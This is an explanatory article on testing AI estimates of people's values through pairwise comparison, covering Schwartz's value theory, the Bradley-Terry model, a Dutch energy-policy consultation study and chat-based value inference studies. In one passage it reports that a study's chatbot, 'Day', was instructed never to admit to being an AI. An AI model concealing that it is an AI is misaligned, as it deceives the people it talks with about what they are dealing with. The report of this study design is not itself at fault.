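# Checking AI-inferred human values against judgements through pairwise comparison

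## What does it mean for an AI to infer a person's values, and what is there to check?

Value inference means estimating what a person treats as important from what they choose, write or say. Researchers now use AI systems to do this from survey answers, policy choices or private chat histories. The results range from an ordered list of values to a written portrait. These estimates can be wrong, and no instrument measures a person's values directly. One way to test them is pairwise comparison. A judge looks at two items, such as two values or two descriptions of the person, and picks the one that matters more or fits better. The researcher then counts how often the AI's estimate leads to the same pick. In the 1920s, the Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone borrowed this technique from the laboratory measurement of sensations for his paper *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*.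 He admitted to compromises "that the psychophysicist would not tolerate".

### Values and value rankings

Most work in this area takes its idea of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) describes values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as "guiding principles in the life of a person or group". Fairness and security are values in this sense because people treat them as important in many settings, and as reasons to choose one action over another. This breadth distinguishes values from attitudes and norms, which usually concern a particular object or kind of act (Schwartz, 2022). *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) also separates values from beliefs, which concern what is true, and from preferences, which concern what a person selects over something else.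 Somebody who takes the train when flying would be quicker has shown a preference, but that choice alone doesn't establish which value, if any, motivated it.

Almost any action serves some values at the expense of others, so the order of importance among values is central to Schwartz's theory. A value ranking is one person's ordering of values, with ties allowed. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a relation, "at least as important as", over a set of values. The relation is reflexive, so each value is at least as important as itself. It is transitive, so if fairness ranks at least as high as security, and security at least as high as pleasure, then fairness ranks at least as high as pleasure. It is also total, so any two values can be compared, and they tie if each is at least as important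 as the other. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that real people may find some values impossible to compare, which a total ordering cannot represent. They adopt one as a first step because it is hard to combine incomplete orderings fairly across many people.

Schwartz's original 1992 theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They are arranged in a circle, where neighbours share a motivation and opposites tend to conflict. Defying authority, for instance, suits both self-direction and stimulation but clashes with conformity. The 2012 revision divides the same circle into 19 values. It splits security into personal and societal security, and universalism into concern for equality and justice, care for nature, and tolerance. Schwartz has always regarded the circle as continuous, like a colour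 wheel, so any division of it is somewhat arbitrary. People may find it hard to tell two neighbouring values apart, let alone rank them.

The questionnaire that goes with the 19 values has 57 items, three for each value. Respondents read one-sentence portraits of a person of their own gender, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and mark how similar that person is to themselves, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The score for each value is the average of its three items. Many studies of AI inference judge the AI by how closely it matches these scores, but some values are measured more reliably than others. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups. In *An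 Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, the reliability coefficient, which approaches 1 when the items for a value rise and fall together, ranged from 0.87 for care for nature down to 0.59 for humility. When an AI's estimate of someone's humility differs from their questionnaire score, the mismatch may therefore be partly due to error in the score.

### From evidence to an estimate

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into identification (which values are relevant in a context), estimation (how an individual ranks those values) and aggregation (what a society's consensus is). Comparing an AI's answers with judgements about one individual, the person concerned, checks estimation. The AI's estimate is that person's inferred values.

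Surveys are the traditional evidence of people's values, but Liscio and colleagues object that direct questions about values often draw incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match behaviour. Choices are closer to behaviour, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses people's choices between train routes. Participants can also give written reasons for their choices, as they did in a Dutch survey on energy policy that asked them to divide points among options. Conversations are the newest source. Yun and colleagues had 20 people text with a chatbot for a month before an AI estimated their values, while *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used 79 existing chat logs from 18 participants on platforms such as WhatsApp and Slack.

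People show different sides of themselves in conversation with different people, so Koo and colleagues build a separate profile for each relationship. In one of their illustrations, a user's messages to an academic advisor express achievement as a value far more strongly than the same user's messages to friends and family. An AI that saw only the messages to the advisor could describe them perfectly and still be wrong about what the user values across situations.

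The estimate itself takes several forms:

- A ranking puts the values in order, with or without ties.
- A set of scores gives each value a number. The language model in *Value Faces* rates each of ten values from 1 (the writer shows the opposite of the value) to 5 (the writer shows it strongly), or marks "no data".
- A written profile describes the person in prose. The same model writes one sentence of analysis for each value.
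- A predictive model forecasts choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score each option on each value, multiply the scores by weights that stand for how much the values count for a group of like-minded people, and add up the results. The option with the higher total is the predicted choice.

Scores or weights on a common scale can be sorted into a ranking, but the ranking can't be turned back into the original numbers because it doesn't record the gaps between them. A person or machine has to interpret a written profile to get an answer about any particular pair.

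### Three claims in one sentence

Liscio and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who has recently installed solar panels. The motive could be concern for nature, thrift if the panels cut the electricity bill, both, or neither; perhaps the buyer just wanted to stop depending on the power company. The purchase looks the same in every case, and a formal proof that applies well beyond solar panels shows that choices alone do not determine preferences. Asking the buyer for reasons helps. If the buyer talks only about money, an AI that had attributed the purchase to concern for nature should reconsider.

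Suppose the AI nonetheless concludes that nature matters more to this buyer than thrift. It is then claiming that the buyer holds certain values, that those values mean something particular in this setting, and that one takes priority over the other. It can be wrong about any one of these and right about the others.

Judging whether a value is present is harder than it sounds. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people mark which of the 19 values they saw in 5,211 social media posts, and agreement between the annotators was low. One post made the point that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it saw a strong expression of concern for equality and nobody saw tradition, but they split over humility because only some took the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others. These people were judging only what a post expresses, and it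 must be harder to establish what its author values. A value can also be wrongly judged absent because it never came up. When Koo and colleagues tried their system without the "no data" option, the models gave low ratings to values that the conversation had never touched.

People can use the same word for a value and mean different things by it. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues note in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* that privacy may mean being left alone or controlling what happens to one's data. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The typical behaviours differed between countries. Yet in a second study, with 677 participants, people could match behaviours to the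 right values even when only people from other countries had suggested them. People in different countries seem to understand the abstract values similarly but think of different examples. Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier research on Turkey, where people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed gender equality less. An AI that assumed a Turkish respondent's "equality" included gender equality would have identified a value the person holds but misunderstood what they meant by it.

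Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues formalize this distinction. They call the meaning of a value in a domain its grounding, which is an ordering of the available options by how well each one serves that value. A person's value system is a set of weights on the values. Their method assumes that a society shares one grounding and that people differ in their weights. This is convenient, but it can make a difference in meaning look like a difference in priority. Suppose two people both put nature above cost, but one supports a large solar park for the sake of the climate and the other opposes it for the sake of the landscape. If the shared grounding counts the park as good for nature, the method will tend to underestimate how much the opponent cares about nature.

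A ranking most directly expresses priority, which too can change with the setting. Someone may put freedom above safety in general but reverse the two in a pandemic. Comparing two value names directly tests only priority, not the other two claims. Suppose the AI wrongly infers that the solar panel buyer respects tradition, and ranks that value last. The buyer will also rank it last, so the AI will pass every comparison that includes tradition despite the error.

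A value can also be missing from the list. Liscio and colleagues (2023) imagine a citizen called Amber whose estimated values look unusual compared with everyone else's after an online debate about COVID-19 rules. The AI may have misinterpreted what Amber did, or the list may lack the value that motivated her. Interpreting her behaviour more accurately would fix only the first problem.

### Why compare in pairs?

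Pairwise comparison has people say which of two values they put first. If they rated each value separately, they could sincerely mark fairness, security, family and freedom all as very important, and the ratings wouldn't show which one they would choose in a conflict. Survey researchers call giving such similar ratings nondifferentiation. Comparison also avoids the problem that one person's 6 on a rating scale may be another person's 5.

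*Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) reports a survey experiment that tested paired comparisons against rating scales with the same question wording. The comparisons took respondents longer, but the resulting measures were more reliable and had higher construct validity, meaning that they behaved more as a measure of the intended concept should. The experiment was exploratory and concerned the values of liberal democracy, so its result may not apply unchanged to Schwartz's values. Ratings are also useful because they can show how much someone cares about each value. Someone who ranks pleasure above tradition may care deeply about both or hardly at all about either, and a bare comparison cannot distinguish the two cases. Asking how much more important one value is than the other, as in *Online Assessment of Value Preferences by Paired Comparisons* (2008),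 partly helps, but it measures only the gap between the values and not the absolute importance of either.

The other cost is the number of questions. Each of n items can pair with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so the number of distinct pairs is

n(n − 1)/2.

Five values make 10 pairs, which a person can answer in a few minutes. Schwartz's original ten values make 45 pairs, and the 2008 study presented all of them. Nineteen values make 171 pairs, three times the number of items in the questionnaire, so researchers have good reason to ask about only some of the pairs and estimate the rest.

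### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard tool for that estimate is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). Each item has a strength, a positive number. If item A has strength a and item B has strength b, then

P(A chosen over B) = a / (a + b).

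The model assigns a probability to each possible answer because people sometimes answer the same question differently. Fitting it usually means finding the strengths that make the observed answers most likely.

Suppose someone picks nature over thrift two times out of three, and thrift over tradition three times out of four. Strengths of 6 for nature, 3 for thrift and 1 for tradition reproduce both figures, since 6/(6 + 3) = 2/3 and 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4. They also predict that this person would choose nature over tradition, a pair nobody has asked about, with probability 6/(6 + 1), or about 86 percent.

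Multiplying all three strengths by ten would change none of these probabilities. The model recovers relative importance only, so it has the same blind spot as the comparisons that feed it. Many papers write the strengths as exponentials, a = e^u and b = e^v, where u and v are the utilities of the two items. The probability then depends on the difference between the utilities alone:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − v)).

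Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply this version to train routes, where a route's utility is its weighted total over the values. Comparisons between concrete options can thus reveal the weights of values that nobody compared directly.

The model derives all 171 pairwise probabilities among nineteen values from 18 free numbers (19 strengths, less one because only their ratios count). This relies on a strong assumption that the person's choices follow a single underlying order. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, and no set of strengths can reproduce that pattern. The same is true of a person who reliably puts family above career, career above religion and religion above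 family. The model will still return three strengths for this person, but they will misdescribe at least one of the three choices.

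## How does a pairwise check work from start to finish?

The Dutch energy survey is a good worked example because Liscio and colleagues describe nearly every step between the residents' answers and the final count. They add up points and count mentions instead of fitting a Bradley-Terry model, so a reader can redo much of the calculation by hand and see why a value ranks where it does. The study began as a conference paper in 2022, grew into a longer preprint in 2024, and appeared in its final version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025.

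### The consultation

In April and May 2020, the organisers of an online consultation asked residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands, what they found important for future decisions on energy policy. Earlier sustainable energy projects had met public resistance, and the organisers hoped to avoid more. The 1,376 participants each had 100 points to divide among six policies. Under three of them, the municipality would take the lead, inhabitants would do it themselves, or the market would decide. Under the other three, the region would concentrate large-scale generation in a few places, specialise in energy storage, or become a major energy supplier for the country.

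Participants could then explain each choice in a short text, which Liscio and colleagues call a motivation. In total, 876 participants wrote 3,229 motivations, while the other 500 gave only points.

Four annotators read the motivations and marked the words that had to do with values. They did not work from Schwartz's list. They studied some value theory first, then built up a list from the texts themselves and settled on 18 values. Liscio and colleagues kept five of these for their analysis:

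- cost-effectiveness (no waste, and projects that pay)
- nature and landscape
- leadership (somebody, often the municipality, takes charge)
- cooperation
- self-determination (residents make their own decisions about renewable energy)

Each of the five has at least 250 mentions. "Necessity" had 431, but the researchers dropped it because they didn't consider it a well-formulated value. A short list keeps the example manageable, but these five values account for only 2,098 of the 4,433 annotations, according to the counts in Liscio, Siebert and colleagues' journal appendix. A resident who cared most about sharing the benefits and burdens fairly would still get a ranking that leaves out fairness.

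### From points to a ranking

Points are assigned to policies, so the researchers connect policies to values with a table they call a value-option matrix. It has a 1 where a value is relevant to a policy and a 0 where it isn't. Every participant starts with the same matrix, in which a value counts as relevant to a policy if it is mentioned in support of that policy in at least 20 motivations across all participants.

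The choices-only method (C in the paper) then gives each value the points of all the policies it is relevant to. If VO(v, o) is the entry for value v and policy o, and c(o) is the number of points a participant gave that policy, the score of the value is

U(v) = Σ VO(v, o) × c(o), summed over the six policies.

Liscio and colleagues work through the example of a participant who divides the points as 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20. A dash in the table below marks a zero in the matrix.

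| Policy | Points given | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipality takes the lead | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Inhabitants do it themselves | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Market decides | 30 | 30 | – | 30 | 30 | – |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 20 | 20 | 20 | – | – | – |
| Energy storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
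| Major energy supplier | 20 | 20 | 20 | – | 20 | – |
| **Score** | 100 | **100** | **70** | **60** | **80** | **30** |

Sorting the scores gives the ranking: cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, self-determination.

Cost-effectiveness would have come first whatever this person had done. Its column has no dashes, so it always receives every point a participant assigns. Another value can at most tie with it, and only if that value is relevant to every policy the participant supports. Liscio and colleagues point this out themselves.

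The first two rows are at least as much of a problem, because all five values are relevant to both policies, so points for either one raise every score equally and leave the order unchanged. These were the two most popular policies, averaging 29 and 22 points, so about half of the participants' points have no effect on their rankings. A resident who gives all 100 points to inhabitants doing it themselves presumably cares a good deal about self-determination, but all five values tie in that resident's ranking.

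Leadership can gain on other values only through points for the market, although 349 of its 458 mentions come from people explaining why the municipality should take the lead. The matrix records both 349 mentions and 20 mentions as a 1. Leadership ranks last on average in the choices-only rankings, statistically level with self-determination, but it ranks first when the researchers use motivations alone.

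### What the motivations change

Liscio and colleagues also turn to the motivations for a philosophical reason. They adopt Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that people who value something treat considerations about it as reasons when they decide what to do. If a value shaped a choice, it should appear in the person's explanation of that choice. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the study, gives the example of a user called Alice. Alice may value online privacy and still share a photo from her conference presentation, because social recognition matters more to her in that case. But if privacy never counts as a reason when she decides what to do, she probably doesn't value it.

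The argument is weaker for short survey comments than for Alice. People leave out what seems obvious to them, and they can give a respectable reason for a choice they made on instinct. Liscio and colleagues say they are modelling only valuing as a deliberate process, not intuitive moral decisions, but they can't tell from the data which residents deliberated.

The motivations-only method (M) is the simplest way to use the motivations, and it ignores the points. It counts how many times a person's motivations mention each value and ranks the values by that count. This leaves many ties, especially for people who wrote little.

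The tie-breaker method (TB) starts from the choices-only ranking and uses a person's motivations only to break ties. Suppose someone divides the points 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0, which leaves leadership and cooperation tied at 80. If this person mentions cooperation but not leadership in their motivations, cooperation moves ahead. If they mention both or neither, the tie stays.

A third method (MC) lets motivations overrule choices. It looks for a value that the participant mentions in explaining a policy but that ranks below another value which appears in none of the motivations. It then assumes that the unmentioned value was irrelevant to that policy for this person, changes the 1 in the matrix to a 0, and recalculates the scores. (The published pseudocode leaves out the condition that the higher value must appear in no motivation, so anyone repeating the study would have to decide which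 version to follow.)

The participant in the table might write that large-scale generation in a few places would spare the rest of the countryside, and that if inhabitants generate the energy themselves, the panels will be on roofs, where they spoil nobody's view. Both motivations mention only nature and landscape, so cost-effectiveness would lose 20 points for each policy, falling from 100 to 60. Cooperation would lose 20 points for generation by inhabitants, falling from 80 to 60. Nature and landscape would stay at 70 and move from third place to first, ahead of cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation, which would tie at 60.

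Nature and landscape rose only because other values fell, since the correction only changes ones to zeros. If someone mentions cooperation in support of energy storage, cooperation gains nothing, because the matrix has a 0 for that pair.

The last correction (MO) deals with conflicting motivations. Suppose the person who gave 30, 40, 10 and 20 points defends a leading role for the municipality by appealing to leadership, and action by inhabitants by appealing to self-determination. The first motivation suggests that leadership matters more than self-determination, and the second suggests the opposite. The method removes the conflict by treating each value as irrelevant to the policy for which the participant mentioned only the other. Leadership loses 40 points and self-determination loses 30, so the two values the participant named tie for last place with 40 points each.

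This follows from how the correction works. It takes points only from values that the participant has mentioned, so on its own it can only lower them. It makes more sense as preparation for the previous correction, which is how the combined method uses it. That method first resolves conflicts between motivations, then gives motivations priority over choices, and then breaks ties. For the same participant, the second step lowers cost-effectiveness to 30, nature and landscape to 20 and cooperation to 10, which leaves leadership and self-determination joint first.

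### The check

Two outside evaluators familiar with values and with this consultation independently judged a subset of the participants. They saw each participant's division of points and motivations but not the estimated rankings, and the researchers had not described the methods to them. For each participant, they compared up to four pairs of values, which the researchers had drawn at random from cases where the methods' rankings diverged. They could answer that the first value was more important to the participant, that the second was, that the two were equal, or "I do not know" if there was too little information.

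For the imaginary participant who wrote twice about the landscape, an evaluator would probably rank nature and landscape above cost-effectiveness. The combined method and the motivations-only method would match that answer, but the choices-only method would not. When comparing leadership with self-determination, the evaluator would have little evidence and might well abstain.

The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons. Liscio and colleagues set aside the 281 answered "I do not know", leaving 766. Both evaluators had judged the same pair in 269 cases. They agreed on 122 of these (45 percent) and disagreed on 147, giving a kappa of 0.247. Liscio and colleagues base their main result on the 122 agreed pairs to limit the influence of either evaluator's biases. The counts below are derived from the percentages they report.

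| Method | Matches on the 122 agreed pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 87 | 71.3% |
| Motivations only (M) | 84 | 68.9% |
| Motivations overrule choices (MC) | 73 | 59.8% |
| Motivations break ties (TB) | 54 | 44.3% |
| Choices only (C) | 33 | 27.0% |
| Conflicts between motivations (MO) | 27 | 22.1% |

The combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as choices alone. The conference version reported the same numbers of comparisons but a ratio of 3.31. Its matrix marked cooperation as relevant to large-scale generation, although only 17 motivations supported this, below the threshold of 20. The later version changes that entry to 0, which may explain at least part of the drop in the ratio.

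### How much does the result show?

The ratio is less impressive than it sounds because the choices-only method is a weak baseline. It matched 33 of the 122 pairs, while guessing at random among the three remaining answers would match about 41 on average. This may be partly because the pairs were drawn from those on which the methods diverged, but the matrix must also have contributed, since it ignores half the points and always ranks cost-effectiveness first. A better matrix could have weighted each policy's values by how often people mentioned them. Liscio and colleagues suggest using matrix entries other than one and zero in future work. Until somebody tries that on these data, the result is evidence only against this particular way of inferring values from choices.

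Reading what people wrote clearly helped, but the table gives little support for combining the two sources. The combined method beat motivations alone by three pairs. Even if those were the only pairs that one method got right and the other got wrong, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in four. The researchers also tried two orders for the corrections and chose the one that matched the evaluators better. With the order reversed, the combined method's share falls to 68 percent, or 83 pairs, one fewer than motivations alone. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods perform similarly and that confirming the small advantage would require other data.

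The choice between these two methods still matters for the municipality, because two estimates can match the evaluators almost equally well and lead to quite different advice for a policymaker. Leadership ranks first on average when only motivations are used, but in the combined rankings it is one of the bottom three values, with no significant difference between adjacent values in that group.

A more basic problem is that the evaluators read the same motivations that the winning methods rely on. An evaluator who sees two comments about the landscape and none about money will probably conclude that the landscape matters more, and the motivations-only method reaches the same conclusion by counting comments. If this resident had chosen on cost and mentioned the landscape because it sounded better, the evaluator could not have known, and the agreement would still have counted as a success for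 the method.

The evaluators also saw the points, and nobody told them to favour the text. They still agreed with the motivations often, which suggests that informed readers find reasons more revealing than points, at least in this consultation. Liscio and colleagues envisage an AI system that reports its estimate back to the citizen, and an estimate that looks sensible to an informed reader is a reasonable starting point for that conversation. But the check measures whether a method reproduces a reader's interpretation, and the reader may be wrong about the participant.

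The 122 pairs the evaluators agreed on may also be the easy ones. The combined method matched 71.3 percent of the answers on those pairs, compared with 63 percent of the first evaluator's answers and 50.9 percent of the second's. The rate could be higher because agreement filters out careless answers, or because the evaluators agreed mainly when a participant kept mentioning one value and never the other, which is where counting mentions works best. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. No ranking could have matched both evaluators on the 147 pairs they disagreed about, so any method could match both on at most 45 percent of the 269 pairs. The combined method did so on 87 pairs, or 32 percent.

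The 122 pairs could come from as few as 31 people, since each participant contributed at most four. All of them had written enough for two strangers to form a view, so the 71 percent figure shouldn't be applied to the 500 participants who wrote nothing.

Liscio and colleagues accept that relying on third parties limits their results. They mention two partial remedies, recruiting a more diverse group of annotators or having annotators predict how other people would answer, but they think consulting the participants themselves would be most effective. The conference version includes a diagram in which an AI agent asks the user a pairwise question: "Privacy is more important than social recognition to you. Is that correct?" Nobody asked the residents such questions because the consultation had already ended when the researchers did their work. Yun and colleagues later showed people the values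 that an AI had inferred about them, though from chats rather than policy choices.

### Whom should the AI ask first?

In a live consultation an AI could not question everyone, so Liscio and colleagues also tested a way of choosing whom to ask. For each participant, they measured the Kemeny distance between the choices-only ranking and the motivations-only ranking, which for five values runs from 0 to 20. The AI would start with the participants whose two rankings differed most. A large distance might mean that the AI had misread a motivation, in which case the participant could correct it. If the AI had read it correctly, the question might still prompt the participant to reconsider the choice or the reasons for it.

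The evaluators checked rankings calculated from the human annotators' labels, so the 71 percent measures how well the calculation works when people have read and labelled the texts. For the questioning experiment, the researchers trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model with 125 million parameters, to label the motivations. It reached an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. Rankings based on the model's labels differed from those based on the human labels by an average Kemeny distance of 1.88, which is small, though the model had trained on the same texts it was labelling.

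The researchers simulated questioning a participant by revealing the labels that human annotators had already given to that person's motivations. They started with labels for 10 percent of the participants and added 39 more people in each round. They compared their strategy with picking participants at random and with picking the motivations for which the model's predictions were least certain.

Prioritising people whose choices-only and motivations-only rankings were far apart brought no clear gain. All three strategies improved the model at about the same rate, and each came close to its best performance after using roughly 30 percent of the motivations. One likely reason is that the strategy favoured people who had written very little. Their motivations-only rankings consist mostly of ties, so they differ greatly from the choices-only rankings even without any real conflict. These people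 also gave the model less text to learn from. The two rankings for the same person were 8 apart on average, so a large gap was too common to single anyone out. The experiment doesn't show whether real conversations with inconsistent participants would help, since a real participant could say more than which label was right.

### Has anyone repeated the check with newer models?

RobBERT belongs to an older generation of language models, which need hundreds or thousands of labelled examples for a task like this. Current models can answer the evaluators' questions directly from the points and motivations, without a matrix or a separate labelling step. No published study appears to have repeated the pairwise check this way.

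The closest follow-ups test only the labelling. *Leveraging LLMs for subjective value detection in argument statements* (Gorter, 2024) used a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to label 50 motivations from the same consultation. Five computer science students also labelled them, from a list of 54 values. Together, the students found nearly eleven different values in the average motivation, and their agreement was barely above chance. The model's best F1 score was 0.594, when it had to name a single value and the students' most common choice counted as correct. When both the model and the students could name several values, the best score was about 0.2.

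In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) studied a related question with 50 motivations, five annotators and the slightly newer Llama 3.1 of the same size. They had the model predict how a particular annotator would label a text. With no information about the annotator, it scored an average F1 of 0.217. It did better when it also saw how that annotator had judged the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of similar texts, reaching 0.444 for the most predictable annotator.

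Neither study estimated what a resident values, and both used models far weaker than the best ones available now. But their annotators' disagreements matter for the energy study, because the motivations-only method and every correction built on it rely on mentions of values. If five people can find eleven values in one short comment, a ranking that counts mentions depends heavily on who labelled the comments. The energy study's original annotators had a shorter list of values and a round of discussion to settle disagreements, which should have made their labels more consistent but not necessarily closer to what the residents meant.

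Outsiders would find it hard to rerun the check. Liscio and colleagues have made their code public, but Gorter reports that the consultation data are not public.

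## Should the judge be the person concerned or someone else?

The Dutch researchers could no longer question the residents, so they relied on two outside evaluators. A researcher who can still reach the person concerned can ask them which of two values matters more to them, or have an outside evaluator read the evidence and give an opinion. Someone can also predict how the person would answer, which researchers call vicarious annotation.

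These judges can differ even when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose someone is very ambitious but embarrassed about it, and plays it down in every questionnaire. An outside evaluator who has seen them work through most weekends should rank achievement near the top of that person's values, while a good predictor should predict that the person will rank it near the bottom.

### Choosing between two models of oneself

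In the WeBuildAI project, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge models of their own beliefs. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. The organisation wanted an algorithm to recommend a charity for each donation. The researchers modelled each participant's views on who should get the food, then used the models to cast votes on the participants' behalf.

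Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient charities took part. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons between possible recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time and local poverty. A model learned from the answers how much weight the person gave to each factor. In a later session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the model.

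Finally, participants answered 50 new, held-out comparisons and looked at both models, labelled "Model X" and "Model Y". A researcher went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 people who finished chose the learned model as the better description of their beliefs, and five chose their own rules. On average, the learned models predicted 83 percent of the new answers correctly, compared with 78 percent for the handwritten rules. But many participants had built the learned model last, so it may simply have been closer to what they thought by then.

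The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his handwritten rules over his learned model, although the model predicted 90 percent of his new answers and the rules only 76 percent. He thought that policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his own case-by-case answers or anything built from them. A member of the non-profit's staff chose her learned model. Her rules favoured poorer neighbourhoods, while her pairwise answers gave more weight to practical matters such as travel time. She found the rules appealing as an ideal, but she thought that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

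They disagreed about whether a person's real view is the one their choices show or the one they endorse on reflection. Counting matches with held-out choices assumes the first, and the director would have rejected the result.

### A month of chat, then 57 questions

While WeBuildAI modelled opinions about one narrow policy, Yun and colleagues had people judge an AI's estimate of their values in general. The 20 participants, all in their twenties, came from the researchers' personal and professional networks. They chatted with "Day", a bot instructed to act as a good friend and never admit to being an AI. Its instructions did not mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages over about 24 days. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each person's history and answered Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire as if it were that person, giving a score, confidence level and supporting evidence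 for each item.

The participants had also filled in the questionnaire themselves. The AI's answer matched theirs exactly 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6 percent of the time. Two people answering at random would match on 17 percent of items and come within one point on 44 percent, so the AI had clearly learned something. The rank correlation between its value scores and the participants' own was about 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. (The percentages for individual values are all multiples of 1/63, which fits three answers each from 21 people, not 20. The paper doesn't explain this.)

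Closeness on the scale can mislead when most people give similar answers. For freedom of thought, 74.6 percent of the AI's answers were within a point, but weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large misses more than small ones, was only 0.01. Probably nearly everyone in this group rated independent thinking highly, and the AI did too, without being able to tell who cared about it more. Humility had the highest weighted kappa, at 0.48, although only 58.7 percent of the AI's answers were within a point.

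All of these figures treat the participant's questionnaire as the right answer. In the interviews, Yun and colleagues also asked participants to judge for themselves. Each person saw two charts of the 19 values, one from their own survey and one from the AI's answers, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 said that their survey chart represented them better, and five preferred the AI's. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for 15 out of 20 is wide, from 51 to 91 percent, and it assumes a random sample, which this was not.

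The survey was thus both the baseline for the accuracy figures and a contestant in the blind comparison. This gave it an advantage, because the judges had supplied its answers themselves and may partly have been recognising what they had said before. It also creates a puzzle about the five who preferred the AI's chart. If they were right, some of the AI's "errors" on their questionnaires were not errors. If they were wrong, people can't reliably pick out their own values from a chart. One of the study's two yardsticks must have failed for these five people, and nothing in the data shows which. (A sixth participant called the AI's chart better than his survey chart, but the paper lists him as choosing the survey.)

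A fairer test would compare the two charts against evidence that was used to make neither of them. Participants could make some concrete choices a few weeks later, and the researchers could see which chart predicted those choices better. The food pantry director might still object, but at least the survey would no longer be used to judge its own accuracy.

### Do people recognise themselves?

People may accept a description because it is pleasant or vague enough to fit anyone. Yun and colleagues guarded against this with control personas. Before the chart comparison, four versions of an AI answered five questions on each participant's behalf. Two questions were the same for everyone: what responsibility the wealthy have to society, and whether community bonds or individual freedom matter more. The other three were ones the participant would ask a potential friend. Participants rated the unlabelled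 answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

| Persona | What the AI worked from | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-based | The person's conversations | 76% | 79% | 77% | **77%** |
| Survey-based | The person's 19 value scores | 77% | 70% | 72% | **73%** |
| Random | Randomly chosen value scores | 51% | 47% | 54% | **51%** |
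| Opposite | The reverse of the chat-based persona | 37% | 42% | 25% | **35%** |

The percentages are average ratings on a new scale, not shares of correct answers:

alignment = (average rating − 1) / 5.

A rating of 1 becomes 0 percent and a rating of 6 becomes 100 percent, so the random persona's 51 percent means participants rated its answers about midway between "not like me" and "like me". Some gave it middling ratings because its answers sounded nice or could have applied to anyone.

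The large gap between the chat-based and random personas is good evidence that participants could tell an informed imitation from a generic one. The gap between the chat-based and survey-based personas is much less informative, because it is about 0.2 points on the six-point scale, while individual ratings typically varied by more than a full point. The survey-based persona also did slightly better on wealth.

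Style also complicates the comparison. The rating covered both what an answer said and how it said it, because people in the pilot tests judged the two together. The chat-based persona had access to the person's writing, while the survey-based persona had only 19 numbers. An answer could score well because it opened with the right "hmm", even if it misstated the person's values. The opposite persona also did not always give opposite answers. One participant gave both it and the chat-based persona a 6 on the same question because he saw no contradiction between their answers.

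### How people get themselves wrong

The interviews are more revealing than the totals, because participants could inspect the AI's reasoning for every item and explain where they disagreed.

Some of the mistakes were in the survey answers. A trade marketer realised that she had misread several questions about leadership, which the AI had read correctly. A quantitative engineer made a similar discovery. A Korean marketing consultant said that people from her country tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she would be more opinionated, like the AI, if she took the survey again. Another participant had a view about society but found it hard to report because of the survey's wording. She worried that agreeing it was important for her country to be "secure and stable" might make her sound like a Republican.

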